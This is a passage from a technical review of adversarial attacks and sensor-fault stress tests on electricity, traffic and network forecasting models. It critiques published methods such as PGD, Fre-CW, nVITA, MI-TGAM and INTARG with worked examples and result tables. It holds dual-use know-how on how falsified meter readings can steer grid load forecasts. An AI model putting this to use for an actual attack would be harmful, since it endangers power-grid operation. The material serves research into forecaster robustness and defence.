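Like other relative measures, P is higher for the less accurate model when both models' errors rise by the same amount. The LSTM's RMSE rose by 2.4 points, which gives a P of about 0.83, while the same rise would have given the CNN about 0.63. This bias is far too small to explain the gap between the two models, but the experiment doesn't show that LSTMs are more robust than CNNs, because the models had different data, different tasks and very different numbers of inputs. When the limit applies to each input,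 the effects of many small changes add up, so an attacker who can adjust 42,500 wind speeds has far more scope to shift the forecast than one who can adjust eight. Heinrich and colleagues also suspect that the number of inputs explains the gap. A load model with 96 past readings is much closer to the LSTM in this respect.

Heinrich and colleagues had to raise the budget twentyfold, to about 10 m/s, to bring one of the LSTM's forecasts close to a chosen target. The altered wind speeds then often had the same shape as the false power forecast. The researchers take this as a sign that the model was behaving correctly, since it forecast the power that such winds would produce. If so, the weakness is in the data supply, and making the model less sensitive would also make it respond less to real changes in the wind.

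### Attacks on direction, size and timing

Govindarajulu, Amballa and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Attacks on Timeseries Forecasting*, describe three ways an attacker might want to falsify a forecast. A directional attack pushes the forecast up or down toward the target y + a·|y|, where y is the original forecast. They set a to +1 or −1, so the target for a positive value is either twice the original or zero. An amplitude attack targets the original forecast capped at a ceiling, which would hide a peak in demand. A temporal attack applies either of these only to a chosen stretch of time.

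Govindarajulu and colleagues tested the attacks on an LSTM that forecasts one step ahead from windows of five readings, again with the household data. PGD could produce all three effects, but FGSM failed to produce the ceiling because it always uses the whole budget. In the small example, an attacker who wants to move the forecast from 1,044 to 1,050 MW with a budget of 20 MW would overshoot to 1,100 MW with FGSM. An iterative method with steps of 1 MW moves the forecast by 2.8 MW at a time and reaches 1,049.6 MW after two steps. They also adapted a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, but its results were almost identical to those of ordinary PGD.

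To judge how noticeable the attacks were, they compared the distributions of forecast errors with and without an attack, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and it is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap. At a budget of 0.1 on the household data, the statistic was 1.0 for the untargeted PGD attack, 0.70 for the upward attack, 0.12 for the ceiling and 0.04 for a ceiling applied only to a chosen stretch.

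Govindarajulu and colleagues conclude that targeted attacks are harder to detect. This is true for a check on the overall distribution of errors, largely because an attack on a short stretch leaves most of the forecasts unchanged. The operator can calculate these errors only after the actual load is known, but the input readings are available sooner. In larger windows, the perturbations contained high-frequency components that, according to Govindarajulu and colleagues, a simple check on the input's frequencies could detect.

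### Adding a penalty for unusual frequencies

Fre-CW, the method that Feng and colleagues published in August 2025, tries to remove that trace. It adapts an attack on image classifiers by Carlini and Wagner, known as C&W. Instead of moving every reading by a fixed step, C&W treats the altered window as something to optimise, with a loss that includes the size of the change as well as its effect. For forecasting, the loss is

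L_time = ‖x′ − x‖ + MSE(f(x′), y′)

where y′ is the target. Fre-CW adds a second loss on the frequency spectra, written F:

L_freq = |F(x′) − F(x)| + |F(f(x′)) − F(y′)|

The method minimises a weighted sum of two losses. The first keeps the spectrum of the altered window close to that of the original, and the second moves the forecast's spectrum towards the target's. After each step, the method clips the result to the budget of 0.25.

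Feng and colleagues tested the method on PatchTST and on DLinear, a simple linear model. The table shows the mean absolute distance between forecast and target for two of their six datasets, which contain the electricity consumption of 321 customers and hourly readings from a transformer station. Lower values mean a more successful attack.

| Data and model | No attack | PGD | C&W | Fre-CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
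| Customers, PatchTST | 0.247 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.154 |
| Customers, DLinear | 0.255 | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.151 |
| Transformer station, PatchTST | 0.420 | 0.357 | 0.349 | 0.340 |

Adding the frequency loss accounts for only about a tenth of the total movement towards the target. The evidence that it makes the altered series look more normal is even weaker. Feng and colleagues show plots of only one example, in which they see fewer "burrs" than with C&W, and they report no measure of similarity.

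The choice of target also means that the experiment measures how well an attacker can steer the model, not how much harm the steering does. Feng and colleagues set the target at the true future values plus 10 percent of their size, but an attacker would not know the true values. If the rescaled values have a mean square of about 1, a forecast that matched the target exactly would have an MSE of only about 0.01 against the true values. On a second transformer dataset, PatchTST had an MSE of 0.274 without any attack, so a perfect attack would have made the forecast far more accurate.

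Feng and colleagues ran a smaller untargeted test, which aimed only to increase the error. On the second transformer dataset, Fre-CW raised the MSE most, from 0.274 to 0.523, compared with 0.461 for PGD. On the first transformer dataset, PGD raised the MSE from 0.382 to 0.574, while Fre-CW raised it only to 0.513. Feng and colleagues nevertheless claim that Fre-CW outperformed the older methods. Preserving the spectrum rules out some perturbations, so a loss of effect would not be surprising.

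### Changing a single reading

A sparse attack limits the number of altered readings instead of spreading small changes over all of them. The best-known example for forecasting is nVITA, short for n-Values Time Series Attack. It describes each change by three numbers, which give the time step, the variable and the size of the change. It searches for the most damaging combination by differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate changes, mixes and mutates them, and retains those that do more damage. The search needs only the model's forecasts, not its gradient, so it works as a black-box attack, but it has to query the model for every candidate.

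In *Learn from Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to imitate nVITA. They ran the version of nVITA that changes one value per window and collected 100 examples, each with the original window, the position of the change and its size. The network learned to predict the position and size of the change for new windows, without further queries to the target model.

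They measured the error relative to that of a forecaster that always predicts the average, so a value of 1 means that the model is no better than the average. These are the results for German electricity consumption, with a budget of 20 percent of the data's average range:

| Target model | Clean | Imitation | nVITA, one value | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.591 | 0.705 | 0.917 | 1.298 |
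| GRU | 0.541 | 0.620 | 0.883 | 1.134 |
| LSTM | 0.557 | 0.659 | 0.790 | 0.986 |

One well-chosen false value removed most of the CNN's advantage over a simple average. FGSM did more damage, but it could change every value in the window by the same amount. The imitation had about a quarter to a half of nVITA's effect. When Xiao and colleagues multiplied its changes by 1.75, it came closer and in one case did more damage than nVITA, but this allowed it larger changes than nVITA could make.

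The attacks' success depended heavily on the data. On a series of oil prices, neither nVITA nor the imitation had much effect on any model. On oil prices and exchange rates, the imitation picked the same time step as nVITA in at most 20 percent of windows. Learning from past attacks still requires queries, because someone must first run nVITA against a model to create the examples.

Xiao and colleagues consider sparse changes harder to spot than FGSM's, which leave a sawtooth pattern across the whole series, but they don't test either kind against a detector. A single reading that is wrong by 20 percent of the range may stand out from its neighbours more than many small errors would.

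### Pretrained forecasters

All of the models discussed so far learned from the series that the researchers then attacked, or from the same kind of series. A pretrained forecaster instead learns from a large collection of series from many fields, and a user can apply it to a new series without further training. Zhang and colleagues attacked six of these models: TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS, Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS. They used the released versions with their parameters unchanged.

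Publicly releasing a model makes white-box attacks more realistic. A grid operator may keep its own model secret, but if it uses a released model unchanged, an attacker can download the same parameters and compute exact gradients. If the operator fine-tuned the model on private data, the attacker would know less about it and would have to rely on perturbations computed for the public version also working on the fine-tuned one.

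Some pretrained models are hard to attack with gradient methods. Chronos, whose design comes from language models, rounds each reading to one of a fixed set of values, treats these values as words, and predicts the next word. A tiny change to a reading usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient through this step is zero or undefined. Attackers can instead use zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), which estimates the gradient by raising and lowering one reading at a time and comparing the forecasts. In the small example, raising the latest reading by 1 MW increases the forecast by 1.5 MW, so the attacker learns that its weight is 1.5.

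Zhang and colleagues ran PGD for 300 steps and ZOO for 500 queries. ZOO needs two queries per reading, so 500 queries would cover a window of 96 readings fewer than three times. PGD gets the gradient for every reading at each step. If a model withstands ZOO better than PGD, the reason may be ZOO's weaker search rather than the model's robustness.

### The same reading in successive windows

In each of these experiments, researchers search for a damaging change to an input window and record the error. A large error proves that the model overreacts to some small change to that window, but a small error does not rule this out, because a better search might have found a more damaging change. The gap between FGSM and BIM shows how much the search method can matter.

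The search then starts again for the next window and doesn't have to be consistent with the last one, so it can alter the same reading differently in each window. Suppose that an attacker with a budget of 100 MW wants every forecast from the small forecaster to be too high. The noon reading should be 100 MW too high for the first forecast that uses it, 100 MW too low for the second and 100 MW too high again for the third.

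An attacker who could alter each window separately could raise every forecast by 280 MW. If the attacker can only alter a single series, each false reading feeds into three forecasts, with weights that add up to 1.5 − 0.9 + 0.4 = 1, so the average increase over a long run cannot exceed 100 MW. A constant offset would achieve the same increase. In this example, an attacker who doesn't mind the direction of the error can still move successive forecasts up and down by 280 MW by alternately adding 100 MW to the readings and subtracting 100 MW from them.

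The conflict also depends on how often the operator makes a forecast. If the operator made one forecast a day with the 14-hour windows that Mode and Hoque used, no reading would appear in more than one window, and the attacker could alter each window separately. With 96-hour windows, each reading would be used in four daily forecasts. Mode and Hoque, Heinrich and colleagues and the others in this section measured how far a forecast can move when the attacker alters each window separately, but none tested whether one continuous record could contain the changes for all the windows at once.

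## Laboratory attacks on one continuous load series

Two consecutive forecasts can show how an attacker resolves the conflict between overlapping windows. Suppose the three-reading forecaster estimates the load at 13:00 from the readings at 10:00, 11:00 and 12:00. An hour later, it estimates the load at 14:00 from the readings at 11:00, 12:00 and 13:00. The attacker can change each reading by up to 100 MW and wants both forecasts to be too high.

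| | 10:00 | 11:00 | 12:00 | 13:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best change for the first forecast (MW) | +100 | −100 | +100 | |
| Best change for the second forecast (MW) | | +100 | −100 | +100 |
| Weight in the first forecast | 0.4 | −0.9 | 1.5 | |
| Weight in the second forecast | | 0.4 | −0.9 | 1.5 |
| Sum of the weights | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Best single record (MW) | +100 | −100 | +100 | +100 |

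Changes computed separately for each forecast would raise each by 280 MW, but they conflict at 11:00 and 12:00. To get the largest total rise from a single record, the attacker adds up each reading's weights across the forecasts, then raises the reading if the sum is positive and lowers it if the sum is negative. The resulting record still raises the first forecast by 280 MW, but the second by only 20 MW.

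### Adding up the gradients

In February 2026, Su and colleagues published an attack that does the same with deep networks. It keeps one false value for each hour and cuts the altered record into windows, so every window that contains an hour automatically has the same value for it. For each window, the attacker computes the gradient of the forecast error. The attacker then adds up, for each hour t, the gradients from all the windows that contain it:

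g(t) = Σ ∂L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) / ∂x(t), summed over every window i that contains hour t

In each of ten steps, the attack moves every reading by 1 percent of its value in the direction that raises the summed error, up to the limit of 10 percent. The full method, MI-TGAM, also uses momentum, so each step follows a running total of past gradients instead of only the latest one. It needs about as much computation as PGD.

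Adding up gradients can turn an attack into nearly an ordinary offset, which is the best way to keep all of the small forecaster's predictions too high over a long record. If the attacker instead wants to enlarge errors that are positive on some days and negative on others, the best offset may change sign with them. This might explain why the perturbations that Su and colleagues plot look smoother than those of older methods, although they plot very few examples.

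### How much damage a consistent record can do

Su and colleagues used three datasets: hourly readings from an electricity transformer (ETTh1), the consumption of electricity customers, and road traffic. On each they trained four forecasters of different designs: FreTS, a simple feed-forward network; SegRNN, a recurrent network; TimesNet, a convolutional network; and iTransformer, a transformer. They then attacked the fifth of the data that they had kept for testing, and compared MI-TGAM with eight older attacks. These are the white-box results, averaged over the four models:

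| Data | Clean MSE | Rise under PGD | Rise under best older attack | Rise under MI-TGAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (ETTh1) | 0.408 | 4.6% | 6.4% | 10.9% |
| Electricity customers | 0.204 | 5.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% |
| Road traffic | 0.570 | 1.9% | 3.1% | 9.5% |

On the transformer data, MI-TGAM raised the MSE to 0.452. The RMSE rose from 0.64 to 0.67 standard deviations, or about 5 percent, which is modest for an attacker who knows the model completely and may change every reading by a tenth. The average increase was larger for the electricity customers, in large part because iTransformer's MSE rose by 55.6 percent, while the other three models' rose by 15 to 24 percent.

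The comparison with older attacks is less impressive than it looks, because the older methods produce up to 96 different values for the same hour and Su and colleagues adapted them by picking one at random. In the two-forecast example, random choices at 11:00 and 12:00 would raise the two forecasts by a combined 300, 200, 180 or 80 MW. The average is 190 MW, while the best single record achieves 300 MW with the same information. If 60 of 96 windows called for a higher reading and 36 for a lower one, a random pick would go against the majority more than a third of the time.

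A fairer baseline would have followed the majority or averaged the conflicting values. Su and colleagues' own tests suggest that how these conflicts are resolved matters more than the rest of their method. Against SegRNN on the transformer data, MI-TGAM was nearly as strong with one step as with ten, so most of its advantage there seems to come from combining the windows' gradients. With random picks, PGD and four other older attacks lowered SegRNN's error on road traffic by 0.7 to 3.8 percent, though they were meant to raise it.

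For one model, TimesNet on road traffic data, Su and colleagues also let the older attacks give the same hour a different false value in each window. MI-FGSM, the older attack most like MI-TGAM, then raised the MSE by 85.9 percent, and the strongest older attack raised it by 105.3 percent. MI-TGAM, which still had to keep one value per hour, raised it by 15.5 percent. In this comparison, requiring temporal consistency made the increase in MSE about four fifths smaller. A better search might find a stronger consistent attack, so the true reduction could be smaller, and it could differ for other models and data.

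Almost none of the extra damage carried over to other models. When Su and colleagues applied the same inconsistent perturbations to the other three forecasters, MI-FGSM raised their MSE by an average of only 0.2 percent, compared with 0.9 percent for MI-TGAM. An attacker who can't see the model would have gained very little from using inconsistent perturbations.

The consistent perturbations transferred somewhat better on the other datasets. Averaged over all pairs in which one model was used to craft the perturbations and another was attacked, MI-TGAM raised the MSE by 6.5 percent on the transformer data, 8.0 percent on the electricity customers and 2.1 percent on road traffic. The best older attack on each dataset raised it by 4.3, 4.4 and 0.6 percent, respectively. However, SegRNN's forecasts of road traffic became slightly more accurate under MI-TGAM perturbations crafted on each of the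 other three models.

Su and colleagues also varied the window from 48 to 120 readings and found that longer windows led to lower error under attack. Anand and Pappas found the opposite with linear predictors on a noisy sine wave. The results may not conflict, because a longer window can also make a model more accurate before any attack, which alone would lower the error under attack.

All of these white-box results are optimistic for the attacker because the loss compares each forecast with the true future load. The last window that contains a given reading starts with that reading and covers 96 hours, and its forecast covers the next 96. To choose the false value for one hour, the attacker therefore has to know the load for the following 191 hours, or nearly eight days. The altered series is a possible load record, but an attacker could not have produced it as the readings arrived.

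### Keeping the shape of the window

Shen and Li's attack uses cosine similarity to limit changes to the shape of each window. As Su and colleagues describe it, the attack compares three versions of a window: one with the current perturbation, one with every reading raised by the maximum allowed amount, and one with every reading lowered by that amount. It keeps the version with the smallest angle to the original.

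For a load in megawatts, this rule favours flat offsets. With readings of 960, 1,000 and 1,040 MW, adding 100 MW to all three changes the window's direction by only 0.2 degrees, while a zigzag of +100, −100 and +100 MW changes it by 5.2 degrees. This difference disappears if the attacker first subtracts the mean of 1,000 MW, as researchers usually do when they rescale a series. Both changes then shift the direction by 72 degrees. The same change can therefore count as small or large under this rule, depending on where the scale has its zero.

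A similarity rule of this kind also does not make overlapping windows agree. It did not weaken the attack on Su and colleagues' road traffic data, where Shen and Li's attack had exactly the same effect on every model as a simple attack on the MAE without any similarity rule. Both raised TimesNet's MSE by 103.7 percent when each window could have its own false values. On the other two datasets, where both attacks had to fit one record, Shen and Li's attack was slightly weaker than the simple one.

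### When the past is fixed and the future unknown

An attacker who works in real time can alter only the newest reading, because the forecaster has already used the older ones and the next ones do not exist yet. Joe, Shin and Hamm (2022) studied this problem in *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models*, where one of the networks estimates a building's electricity consumption from sensor readings. Their attacker knows the network and trains a second one to predict the coming inputs. At every step, the attacker plans changes to the current and predicted inputs together, applies only the change to the current input, and plans again when the next input arrives.

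On average, this attack was 98 percent as successful as a hypothetical attacker who could see all future inputs. A version that used randomly chosen past inputs instead of predictions was still 93 percent as successful as the predictive attack. Both figures come mainly from classification, where Joe and colleagues counted how often the network produced the label the attacker wanted. For the building, they show that the network's output followed the attacker's target much more closely under the predictive attack than under one that considered only the current step.

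The attacker in those experiments chose the target, so only the future inputs were uncertain. An attacker who wants to make a forecast less accurate also has to guess the actual load. If the forecast is 1,044 MW, raising it increases the error when the load turns out to be 1,030 MW but can reduce the error when the load turns out to be 1,070 MW.

In *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil (2026) tested an attacker who alters traffic readings as they arrive. The models use a mobile network's last six traffic readings to forecast how much capacity it should reserve for the next period. At each step, the attacker estimates the next traffic value and gets three forecasts from the model, with the newest reading unchanged, raised by a fixed amount and lowered by the same amount. The attacker then makes the change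 expected to have the worst outcome, or no change if both would improve the forecast. Earlier false readings stay in the window unchanged, so every forecast uses one consistent record.

Miermont and colleagues measured the outcome with a cost function that penalizes too little capacity much more than too much. With traffic rescaled so that its peak in the training data is 1, any shortfall has a cost of at least 1, because the network then breaks its service agreements. Reserving 0.1 more than the traffic needs has no cost, and each further unit of spare capacity adds 1. A forecast that is 0.05 too low therefore has a cost of about 1, while one that is 0.30 too high has a cost of 0.20.

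On traffic from 25 cells in central Milan, changes of 10 percent of the peak raised the average cost from 0.13 to 0.31 and the share of periods with too little capacity from 2.9 to 10.5 percent. On data from 30 base stations in another network, the same attack raised the cost from 0.13 to only 0.23, and the share of periods with a shortfall from 2.3 to 4.4 percent. The forecasts moved by similar amounts, 21 percent in Milan and 17 percent in the other network. Miermont and colleagues attribute the difference in cost to more of the Milan forecasts starting just above the actual traffic, where a small push downwards causes a shortfall.

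An attacker given the true next value raised the cost in Milan to 3.1 times its normal level. The attacker with imperfect estimates caused about two thirds of that increase. Both attacks did more harm than changes of the same size in a random direction.

Miermont and colleagues simulated the imperfect estimates by adding random noise to the true future values. They scaled the noise to match the accuracy of published traffic forecasters, but it has no bias, whereas a real forecaster might be wrong in the same direction for hours, for example on a holiday. They acknowledge that their figures are therefore an upper bound for an attacker with estimates of that accuracy.

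The experiment doesn't show how much the attacker loses by being unable to change past readings, because even the perfectly informed attacker could change only the newest one. The window was also only six readings long, so the attacker's changes soon filled it and each false reading affected only six forecasts. With 96 readings and a 96-step horizon, the attacker would have to consider effects much further ahead. Miermont and colleagues optimised each change only for the next forecast, and its effect faded over later forecasts once the attack stopped.

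Their budget is also looser than it sounds. If the load peaks at 1,000 MW and falls to 600 MW at night, 10 percent of the peak allows a change of 100 MW at any hour, while Su and colleagues' limit would allow only 60 MW at night.

### Attacking only some of the time

An attacker could also try to stay unnoticed by acting less often. *Temporally Sparse Attack for Fooling Large Language Models in Time Series Forecasting* (Liu and Jiang) limits the number of time steps the attacker may change, because altering a whole series is seldom practical. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, April 2026) instead limits how many forecasts the attacker disturbs.

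INTARG attacks a convolutional network that forecasts household power consumption one step ahead. For each forecast, a second component estimates a prediction interval, a range that should contain the actual value with a chosen probability. It estimates a lower and an upper limit, then widens the range according to how often past values fell outside it. The attacker compares the width of each new interval with recent widths and alters the input only if the new width is among the largest, say the top 10 percent. To alter the input, the attacker uses FGSM, BIM or a variant of BIM with momentum (NI-FGSM).

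Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues compared INTARG with the attacks of Krishan and colleagues, which take no account of the intervals. They used the same household as several earlier studies and 25 houses in Austin, Texas, and report that INTARG disturbed fewer than 10 percent of time steps while causing up to 2.42 times the error of the baseline. The table shows the RMSE on rescaled data for two of their six comparisons:

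| Budget | Household, FGSM: INTARG | Household, FGSM: baseline | Austin, BIM: INTARG | Austin, BIM: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.253 | 0.117 | 0.241 | 0.100 |
| 0.10 | 0.288 | 0.174 | 0.268 | 0.140 |
| 0.15 | 0.297 | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.177 |

INTARG's error covers only the steps it selected for attack, and Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues do not report the clean error for those steps. If the forecaster was already inaccurate there, the error would be high even if the attack added little. Suppose a model normally misses by 20 MW, but by 100 MW during the evening peak. An attack that adds 10 MW to every miss would produce an error of 110 MW if it struck only at the peak and 30 MW if it struck only at other times. It would look almost four times as damaging at the peak, although it added the same amount in both cases.

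The way INTARG selects its steps makes this likely. It attacks when the prediction interval is wide, and a wide interval means that the model is less certain. A model that expects between 900 and 1,100 MW is less confident than one that expects between 990 and 1,010 MW. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues write that wider intervals indicate higher confidence, and they present the method as one that attacks when the model is most confident. Yet the same paper explains that the intervals widen when consumption is volatile and narrow when it is stable. INTARG therefore selects the moments when the forecaster is least certain, when one would expect its clean error to be largest.

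The figures also suggest that most of the gap between INTARG's error and the baseline's existed before any attack. When the budget tripled, INTARG's error on the household rose by only 17 percent, while the baseline's doubled. Extending a straight line through the smallest and largest budgets back to a budget of zero gives an error of about 0.23 for INTARG and 0.06 for the baseline. The same calculation for Austin gives 0.22 and 0.06.

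This estimate is rough because an attack's effect may not grow linearly. For the momentum variant on the household, the same calculation puts the baseline's clean error at 0.22, which can't be right if the other comparison puts it at 0.06. Either the clean error on the selected steps or the change in error over the whole record would resolve the discrepancy.

The advantage also shrinks as the budget grows. The ratio of 2.42 comes from the smallest budget in Austin. With BIM at the largest budget on the household data, INTARG's error was only 1.08 times the baseline's.

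It is also unclear whether INTARG keeps readings consistent between overlapping windows. If the attacker alters one window and leaves the next one clean, the readings the two windows share jump back to their true values. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues do not explain how they handle this.

### What the limits cost, and who judged the result

Requiring temporal consistency appears to weaken attacks the most, based on results for TimesNet on road traffic, but these results are only loosely comparable with those for the other limits. In the mobile network, where the forecast covered a single step, attacks added about a third less cost when the attacker didn't know future values. The reduction would probably be larger over a horizon of 96 steps, since the attacker's own forecasts usually become less accurate further ahead. There is no sign that the cosine similarity limit weakens attacks substantially.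 The effect of attacking infrequently can't be estimated from INTARG until someone reports how much error it added.

None of these studies combined the 96-step windows of Su and colleagues with the fixed past and unknown future of Miermont and colleagues. That combination most closely matches the situation of someone falsifying an electricity load record as it arrives, and an attack under those conditions could raise MSE by much less than the 10.9 percent found on the transformer data.

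Researchers have mostly relied on their own judgment to decide whether the altered series would pass for normal. Su and colleagues judged from plots of one randomly chosen window that their attack preserved the series' natural appearance. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026), a study of electricity price forecasts, also relies on plots, and puts the highest attack rate that could stay stealthy at 0.1. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) argues for changing only a few inputs to a load forecast because operators are more likely to notice many changes. That seems reasonable, but testing it would require showing operators both kinds of change.

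*TSFool* (2022) tested altered series on people, though its attacks targeted classifiers. First, 65 volunteers saw an altered series beside examples of its original class and of the class the model wrongly chose. They thought five of the seven series were closer to the original class. They then compared versions of the same series altered by TSFool and by PGD, and in all seven cases favoured the one that scored better on the researchers' own measure of camouflage. The volunteers always had genuine examples of the right class in front of them, whereas a grid operator has to judge readings against the weather, the calendar and a memory of similar days.

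## Stress tests with level shifts and faulty sensors

Meters can fail without being attacked. They freeze, lose their calibration or drop out, and the forecaster then receives faulty readings. Researchers can simulate these faults without knowing anything about the model, so they can run the same test on many models. Most of these tests include a false offset, but few include a real level shift.

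### Eight faults and an unchanged future

SensorFault-Bench, the benchmark by Windmann and colleagues, corrupts the input readings but not the future values. It uses four datasets, none of which measures the total demand on a grid. ETTh1, the transformer data from earlier sections, has seven series (six load measurements and the oil temperature), and the model forecasts all of them 96 hours ahead. The second dataset is road traffic at 862 freeway sensors, which the model also forecasts 96 hours ahead. For the other two, the model forecasts a single series six hours ahead, which is the power of a wind turbine in one and fine-particle pollution at a station in Beijing in the other.

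Every fault has a severity from 0 to 1. This table gives the strongest setting, converted for a load with a mean of 1,000 MW and a standard deviation of 200 MW:

| Fault | Change at full severity | Effect on the example load |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Constant offset of 0.75 standard deviations | +150 MW on every reading |
| Attenuation | Deviations from the long-run mean shrink to a quarter | 1,200 MW becomes 1,050 MW |
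| Noise | Random noise of 1 standard deviation | Typical error of 200 MW |
| Spike | One reading rises by 7.5 standard deviations | +1,500 MW for one hour |
| TimeStretch | Half the window runs at a fifth of normal speed | The daily cycle takes five days |
| TimeCompress | Half the window runs at ten times normal speed, then repeats the last value | The daily cycle takes 2.4 hours |
| StuckSensor | Readings freeze for almost the whole window | One value for 95 hours |
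| MissingData | The last valid value fills a gap of half the window | One value for 48 hours |

For each forecast, the benchmark draws a severity at random. MissingData affects every series at once, while the other faults affect only some of them, and the number grows with severity to at most half. On ETTh1, these other faults affect two of the seven series on average. Windmann and colleagues average the squared error over 10,000 test windows and divide it by the clean error. A model's degradation score is its highest ratio across the eight faults, so a score of 1.3 means its MSE rose by 30 percent.

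The strongest settings are deliberately harsh, and Windmann and colleagues don't claim that these settings reflect how often or how badly real meters fail. An operator would notice a 1,500 MW spike on a 1,000 MW load. The benchmark also draws a new fault for every window, so the same hour can have different values in different windows. This matters less here than in an attack, because nothing in the test exploits the inconsistency.

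### What the offset test can detect

Windmann and colleagues motivate the Drift fault with sensor wear that gradually moves the reading away from the true value, but their formal definition adds the same amount to every reading in the window. A gradual version, in which the offset grows linearly to one standard deviation, appears only among seven extra faults reserved for training. A growing offset would be a different test because it tilts the window, and a model may extend that tilt into its forecast as if it were a trend.

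Because a model with instance normalisation passes a constant offset on in full, it's possible to estimate its Drift result in advance. If the model handles each series separately, as PatchTST does in its original design, and its clean errors average about zero, the offset adds its own square to the squared error. On ETTh1, the average addition to the MSE is

0.75² × average of (k / 7) · s² ≈ 0.071

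where s is the severity and k the number of affected series at that severity. PatchTST's clean MSE on ETTh1 is 0.431, so the offset would raise it by only about 17 percent, although the model has failed completely to ignore the fault.

Windmann and colleagues also ran ETTh1 with oil temperature as the only target. PatchTST's clean MSE was then 0.111 at a horizon of 96 hours and 0.018 at 6 hours. Adding the same 0.071 would multiply these errors by about 1.6 and 5. The model's response to the offset is identical in all three cases, and only the clean error in the denominator differs. Windmann and colleagues measured worst-fault scores of 1.31, 1.76 and 6.22 for PatchTST in the three tasks, which is consistent with these estimates. In each task another fault did more damage than the offset, so the worst-fault score does not measure how the model handled the offset.

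A low degradation score on ETTh1 is therefore weak evidence that a model can reject a false level. A model that compares the seven series has some chance of rejecting one, because about five of them are usually unaffected. In that respect the benchmark is easier than forecasting from a single load series, where nothing in the window shows that the level is false.

### Accuracy with and without faults

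These are the ETTh1 results for forecasts of all seven series 96 hours ahead. ModernTCN is a convolutional network, TSMixer is a simple feed-forward network, and Chronos-2 is a pretrained model that Windmann and colleagues used without further training. The seasonal naive forecaster repeats the previous day's values.

| Model | Clean MSE | MSE under worst fault | Degradation | Worst fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
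| PatchTST | 0.431 | 0.566 | 1.31 | StuckSensor |
| DLinear | 0.438 | 0.548 | 1.25 | StuckSensor |
| ModernTCN | 0.462 | 0.562 | 1.22 | StuckSensor |
| TSMixer | 0.475 | 0.555 | 1.17 | StuckSensor |
| Chronos-2 | 0.496 | 0.718 | 1.45 | StuckSensor |
| Seasonal naive | 0.634 | 0.817 | 1.29 | MissingData |
| GRU | 0.664 | 0.707 | 1.06 | MissingData |

The GRU has the best degradation score but the highest error on clean data, where even repeating the previous day's load is more accurate. When a model responds little to its input, faulty input changes its forecasts little. DLinear degrades more than the GRU, but its forecasts under its worst fault are still more accurate than the GRU's on clean data.

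How much the rankings disagree depends on which two are compared. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. In this table, it is −0.32 between clean error and degradation, but 0.64 between clean error and error under the worst fault. The four most accurate models on clean data are also the four most accurate under faults, though in a different order. Their errors under faults differ by at most 0.018, so choosing a model by clean error would have added very little error under faults on this dataset.

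On other datasets, the most accurate model on clean data could fall further behind under faults. On the traffic data, PatchTST had the lowest clean MSE, 0.453, but its MSE was 0.759 under its worst fault, and ModernTCN did better on that second measure. On the wind turbine data, ModernTCN and DLinear were slightly ahead of the GRU on clean data and behind it under faults. Windmann and colleagues repeated the training with two more random seeds, and the best model on each measure did not change. Degradation scores for the same model usually varied by no more than 0.12 between seeds, but that is more than the gap between DLinear and ModernTCN on ETTh1.

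Some of these increases exceed the average rise of 10.9 percent that Su and colleagues achieved on the same dataset with their temporally consistent attack. This doesn't show that faults are more dangerous than attacks of equal size, because the average Drift offset is 0.375 standard deviations, 50 percent above the 0.25 limit in Fre-CW, and the other faults can replace most of a window.

Chronos-2 degraded more than any other model on ETTh1 and on the traffic data. On the two tasks with a single target, it degraded less than almost every other model, but its clean forecasts were no better than repeating the last value. Windmann and colleagues conclude that it has either high clean error or low robustness on every dataset. Their variation on ETTh1, with oil temperature as the only target, makes the finding of low robustness less certain. There, Chronos-2 went from the highest degradation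 of the seven forecasters to the second lowest at a horizon of 96 hours, and from the second highest to the second lowest at 6 hours. At 96 hours, frozen or missing readings did the most damage when all series were targets, and noise or attenuation did the most when oil temperature was the only target. Chronos-2's weakness on ETTh1 thus seems to concern frozen readings in particular.

*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark, distinguishes observation-level faults from mechanism-level faults, which disturb the structure that produces the readings. Observation-level faults preserved the ranking of models by clean accuracy, but mechanism-level faults reshuffled it and caused all of the catastrophic failures. The pretrained models were the most accurate on clean data and the most fragile. Both benchmarks show that a pretrained model can be fragile, but only *TS-Fault* shows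 pretrained models to be the most accurate on clean data. Zhao and colleagues also report that, more generally, clean accuracy and robustness are negatively correlated, though relative measures of damage are biased towards finding such a correlation.

### What normalisation and robust training change

Windmann and colleagues added RevIN, the reversible form of instance normalisation, to four of their models. They left out PatchTST because it already normalises each window. The average changes in MSE, and in the degradation score, were:

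| Data | Change in clean MSE | Change in MSE under worst fault | Change in degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing pollution | +0.005 | +0.025 | +0.05 |
| Wind turbine | −0.001 | +0.037 | +0.11 |
| ETTh1 | −0.045 | +0.010 | +0.12 |
| Road traffic | −0.063 | +0.071 | +0.27 |

RevIN made forecasts on ETTh1 and the traffic data clearly more accurate when the sensors worked. This fits its purpose of letting a model follow levels that differ from those in its training data. Under the worst fault, it raised the error on all four datasets with every seed.

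Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common faults are. On ETTh1, RevIN's gain of 0.045 on clean data outweighs its loss of 0.010 under the worst fault unless that fault is present more than 80 percent of the time. The threshold is about 47 percent on the traffic data and about 3 percent on the wind turbine data. On the pollution data, RevIN was not worth using at all. This calculation treats every unit of squared error as equally bad, so an operator who cares mainly about rare, large errors would weigh the gains and losses differently.

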